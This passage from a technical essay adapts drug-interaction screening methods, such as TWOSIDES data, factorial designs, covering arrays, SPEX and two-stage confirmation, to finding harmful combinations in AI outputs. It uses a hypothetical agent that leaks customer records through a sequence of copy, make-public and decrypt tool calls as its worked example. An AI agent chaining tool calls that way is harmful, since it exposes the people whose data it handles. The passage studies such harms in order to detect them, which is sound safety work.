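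Some searches are much larger. TWOSIDES, which Nicholas Tatonetti's research group published in 2012, is a database of signals from US reports. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* counts 868,221 signals that researchers could not clearly attribute to either drug alone, plus about 3.8 million in which the pair scored higher than either drug. The database's 645 drugs could form 207,690 pairs. Jimenez and Paccanaro (2026) report in *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* that 63,473 of these pairs, almost a third, have at least one signal. That is an average of 73 signals per flagged pair, which is hard to believe if they are all separate interactions.

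Researchers have followed up only a small part of this list. The creators of the database tested 596 interactions between classes of drugs in hospital records. They found related long-term changes in laboratory results for 395 of these, 47 of which also showed short-term changes. *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* warns against treating the signals as causal, because clinical studies may not have validated most of them.

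Many of the signals have instead become training data for machine learning. Jimenez and Paccanaro trained a model on the signals available up to 2009 and tested whether it could predict those added by 2014. Success on this test doesn't show that the drug pairs injure people, because the later signals may repeat the reporting biases of the earlier ones.

Missing signals are also a problem. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* found published evidence for some interactions that TWOSIDES lists as absent. It also dismisses some listed side effects as meaningless, including "road traffic accident". That side effect may be meaningful, since two drugs that cause drowsiness could well make someone crash, and a later drug study used crashes as an outcome.

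### Grouping components and filtering pairs

The simplest way to reduce the number of tests is to group similar components. Sorting 500 components into 50 groups of ten leaves 1,225 pairs of groups to test instead of 124,750 pairs of components. But this assumes that the members of a group behave alike. If only one of the 100 component pairs within a pair of groups is dangerous, with a contrast of 1.6 percentage points, and all 100 are equally common, the contrast for the pair of groups is only 0.016 points, which the search would almost certainly miss.

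A plausibility filter keeps only combinations that someone has a reason to suspect. *Opioid Drug-Drug-Drug Interactions and Unintentional Traumatic Injury* used one to search US insurance data for dangerous triples. It started with pairs of an opioid and another drug that patients often received with it, then ran thousands of studies of what happened when a third drug was added. The outcomes included injuries and the crashes mentioned above. *Population-based screening to detect benzodiazepine drug-drug-drug interaction signals* did the same for benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. It compared each person's injury rate on all three drugs with their rate on the starting pair.

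An analyst of an AI output with 500 components could choose 100 suspicious pairs, such as a tool call that copies a file and another that publishes it, and combine each pair with each of the other 498 components. This gives at most 49,800 triples instead of 20.7 million. The approach depends on experts, or the AI model that suggests the pairs, being able to recognise where the danger might start.

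Other filters keep only the most common drugs. *Comparative thromboembolic risk and polypharmacy-related drug–drug interaction signals among antidiabetic medications* tested diabetes drugs only in combination with the 50 other drugs most common in the whole US database. A new drug would rarely make such a list, so this filter would probably have excluded cerivastatin in its first months on the market.

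A frequency filter should use the number of joint outputs, not the number of joint harms. The *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model* study applied this rule, keeping only drug pairs with more than 50 reports of any kind, which left 81,312 of about 696,000 possible pairs. The Japanese comparison instead filtered by harm, including only pairs with at least one report of the skin reaction. Filtering by harm removes many pairs that had few cases by chance and keeps those that had more, so a 5% test will give false alarms for more than 5% of the remaining pairs.

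### Testing half the combinations

A *fractional factorial design* tests a balanced selection of the possible combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used one to study five changes to the design and training of a small language model. Testing every combination would have required 32 versions, but Sengupta trained only 16: five with one change, ten with three and one with all five. The study measured prediction error, not safety.

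The design can estimate all ten pairwise interactions, even though none of these versions has exactly two changes. For any two changes, four of the 16 versions have both, four have neither, four have only the first, and four have only the second. The analyst compares the averages of these four groups, which also balance the other three changes as far as possible. Sengupta found that the largest improvements were mostly additive, and that the small interactions reappeared when the training runs were repeated with a different random seed.

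Testing fewer combinations causes *aliasing*, which means the design cannot distinguish certain effects from each other. Here, each pairwise interaction is mixed with the three-way interaction among the other three changes.

This could make a safety test seriously misleading. In the earlier example, an agent leaks customer records only if it makes all three of the tool calls that copy an encrypted file, make the folder public and decrypt the file. Suppose a developer adds two harmless calls, one that sends a status email and one that renames a log, and tests the same selection of 16 combinations. The records leak in two of them, one with only the three dangerous calls and one with all five. The leak rate is therefore 25% when both harmless calls are present, 25% when both are absent and 0% when only one is present. Their contrast is 25 − 0 − 0 + 25 = 50 percentage points, although neither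 contributes to the leak.

Sengupta repeated the 16 tests and found that the random variation between runs was only about a sixth of the initial estimate. This made smaller effects detectable, but the repeats could not separate the aliased effects. Testing the other 16 combinations would separate them. An aliased effect can also cancel a real pairwise interaction, so a contrast near zero does not prove that a pair is safe unless interactions among three or more components are small.

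For ten components, a design that keeps all pairwise interactions separate from each other needs 128 of the 1,024 combinations. Such designs suit a dozen suspicious components better than a catalogue of 500, because each component appears in about half of the tested outputs. With 500 components, each output would contain about 250 recommendations, more than any ordinary answer contains.

### Covering arrays

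Software testers often face hundreds of settings that might cause a fault in some combination. A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for each pair of settings. For 500 on/off settings, 13 tests can cover all four combinations of every pair.

Those 13 tests also turn on roughly half the settings at a time. If an answer can contain only ten components, it covers 45 pairs, so including every pair at least once takes about 2,800 answers or more, still far fewer than 124,750 separate tests.

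Testing with covering arrays assumes that a faulty combination fails every time it appears and that nothing else in the test hides the failure. Software faults often meet the first condition, but harmful advice usually doesn't. If a pair causes harm 2% of the time, it must appear about 149 times to have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once. Repeating each of 2,800 answers 149 times would take about 417,000 answers. A safety warning elsewhere in an answer could also break the second condition by preventing the harm the pair would otherwise cause.

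A covering array finds answers that fail, but it does not estimate the interaction contrast. Any of the ten components in a failed answer, or any of their 45 pairs, could be responsible, so the developer has to remove components one or two at a time to find the cause.

### Searching for a few strong interactions

Some algorithms search for interactions without listing the combinations. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for parts of a model's input. In its example, a film review includes the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, while SPEX identifies the two words as a pair.

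SPEX hides different sets of words and records how the model's output changes. It chooses the sets so that each measurement combines many possible interactions (deliberate aliasing). If only a few interactions are large, most measurements will contain at most one of them. SPEX then shifts the pattern of hidden words. Each interaction changes sign in its own way under these shifts, and the sequence of signs identifies the words involved. An error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, makes the identification more reliable.

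The method can handle about 1,000 input parts. With 100 parts, there are about 79 million combinations of up to five parts, and the method needs around 20,000 model runs to search them for interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by a factor of ten. It trains decision trees to imitate the model, then reads the interactions from the trees.

Both methods assume that few interactions matter and that these involve few parts. Recent evidence supports this assumption for language models' inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's outputs closely. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) sets out conditions under which so few interactions should be enough. One is that the model does not rely on interactions among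 very many parts, so both methods might miss a harm that needs many parts at once.

ProxySPEX also assumes that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that when several parts interact strongly, smaller sets of those parts also have strong effects. In tests on film reviews and image captions, this was true more than 80% of the time. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the decision trees did worse when the assumption was false.

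A developer could adapt either method to outputs by deleting sentences from an answer and having a judge score what remains. This is only a proposal, and it would find interactions within one answer, not across a log. A yes-or-no verdict on a rare harm gives much less information per run than the continuous scores used in these studies. A close match to the model's average behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the method has found a rare but deadly combination.

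### How screening can discard the most important pairs

Testing all 500 components separately and then pairing only the risky ones discards every pair in which both parts are harmless alone. Sentence-by-sentence checks miss these pairs too. The shortcut does reduce the search, since only 1,225 pairs remain if 50 components look risky.

Suppose the risk is 0.1% when a response recommends neither product, 0.1% when it recommends either alone, and 2.0% when it recommends both. Recommending bleach alone adds no risk, so no amount of testing that recommendation alone will reveal the problem.

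When two parts are each harmless alone, the average effect of one may still reveal their interaction. If half of the tested answers recommend ammonia, as in a factorial experiment, recommending bleach raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points on average. The interaction is therefore hierarchical in the sense that ProxySPEX requires. In a log where only 1% of answers recommend ammonia, the average effect shrinks to 0.019 points. Detecting that would take about 480,000 answers that recommend bleach and as many that don't.

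Average effects can also miss dangerous components. In the earlier example about blood-pressure tablets, "stop taking your current tablet" and "start taking this new one" are each dangerous alone but safe together. If the two dangers are equally large, each sentence raises the risk in the half of the experiment where the other is absent and lowers it equally in the half where the other is present, so its average effect is zero. Testing each sentence alone would reveal the danger. An analyst who has to screen single components should therefore check both their average effects and their effects alone.

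A search can also deliberately favour combinations of parts that look harmless alone. The *Propensity score‐adjusted three‐component mixture model* study reports that its method gives high priority to drug pairs in which neither drug seems to raise the risk. One likely reason is its multiplicative rule, which predicts a high joint risk for two harmful drugs but only the background risk for two harmless ones. For AI outputs, such a ranking would complement existing checks, which look for parts that are dangerous alone.

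### Screening on one data set and confirming on another

A two-stage search can use a lenient threshold without accepting every false alarm. A developer could run it as follows.

1. Screen all the pairs in a log, and choose the 100 with the highest expected harm.
2. Write down the components, the harm outcome and the no-interaction rule for each pair before collecting more data.
3. Test the 100 pairs in factorial experiments on new requests.
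4. Apply Bonferroni to these 100 tests only, which gives a threshold of 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005.

With the original cleaning rates, each pair needs about 1,870 responses per version, for a total of about 750,000. Running experiments on all 124,750 pairs with the full Bonferroni correction would take about two billion responses.

The second stage must use new data, because some of the chosen pairs had extra harms by chance, and the same excess would appear if they were tested again on the same log. Splitting the log in half solves this problem but leaves the confounding in place, since the same kinds of request appear in both halves. An experiment with randomly assigned components addresses both problems.

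Drug researchers took a similar approach in *Coupling Data Mining and Laboratory Experiments to Discover Drug Interactions* (2016), searching 1.8 million reports for pairs of drugs that might disturb the heart's rhythm. The top candidate was the antibiotic ceftriaxone with lansoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. In hospital records, patients taking both were 1.4 times as likely to have a severely prolonged QT interval, a warning sign on a heart tracing. In the laboratory, the combination blocked a channel that helps the heart reset between beats. The researchers also tested lansoprazole with a related antibiotic that the search had not flagged, and found no significant effect in either the records or the laboratory.

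In *Ceftriaxone and the Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia, Cardiac Arrest, and Death*, Bai, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) then looked for actual injuries among 31,152 hospital patients taking ceftriaxone. After adjustment, the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm or cardiac arrest was 1.7 percentage points higher with lansoprazole than with similar stomach drugs (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3). This supports the signal but doesn't confirm it. Deaths were 7.4 points higher, far more than the extra heart problems could explain, which suggests that the lansoprazole patients were sicker in ways the adjustment missed. Every patient took ceftriaxone, so the study cannot show how lansoprazole compares with the other stomach drugs without ceftriaxone.

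The second-stage experiments can't find interactions that the first-stage screen missed. If the screen catches 60% of the real interactions and the experiments confirm 80% of those, the search finds 48%. To estimate how many the screen misses, the developer can add a random sample of unflagged pairs to the experiments. Even if 300 such pairs showed no interaction, and the experiments were sensitive enough to detect one, by the rule of three up to 1% of the unflagged pairs, or about 1,250, could still interact.
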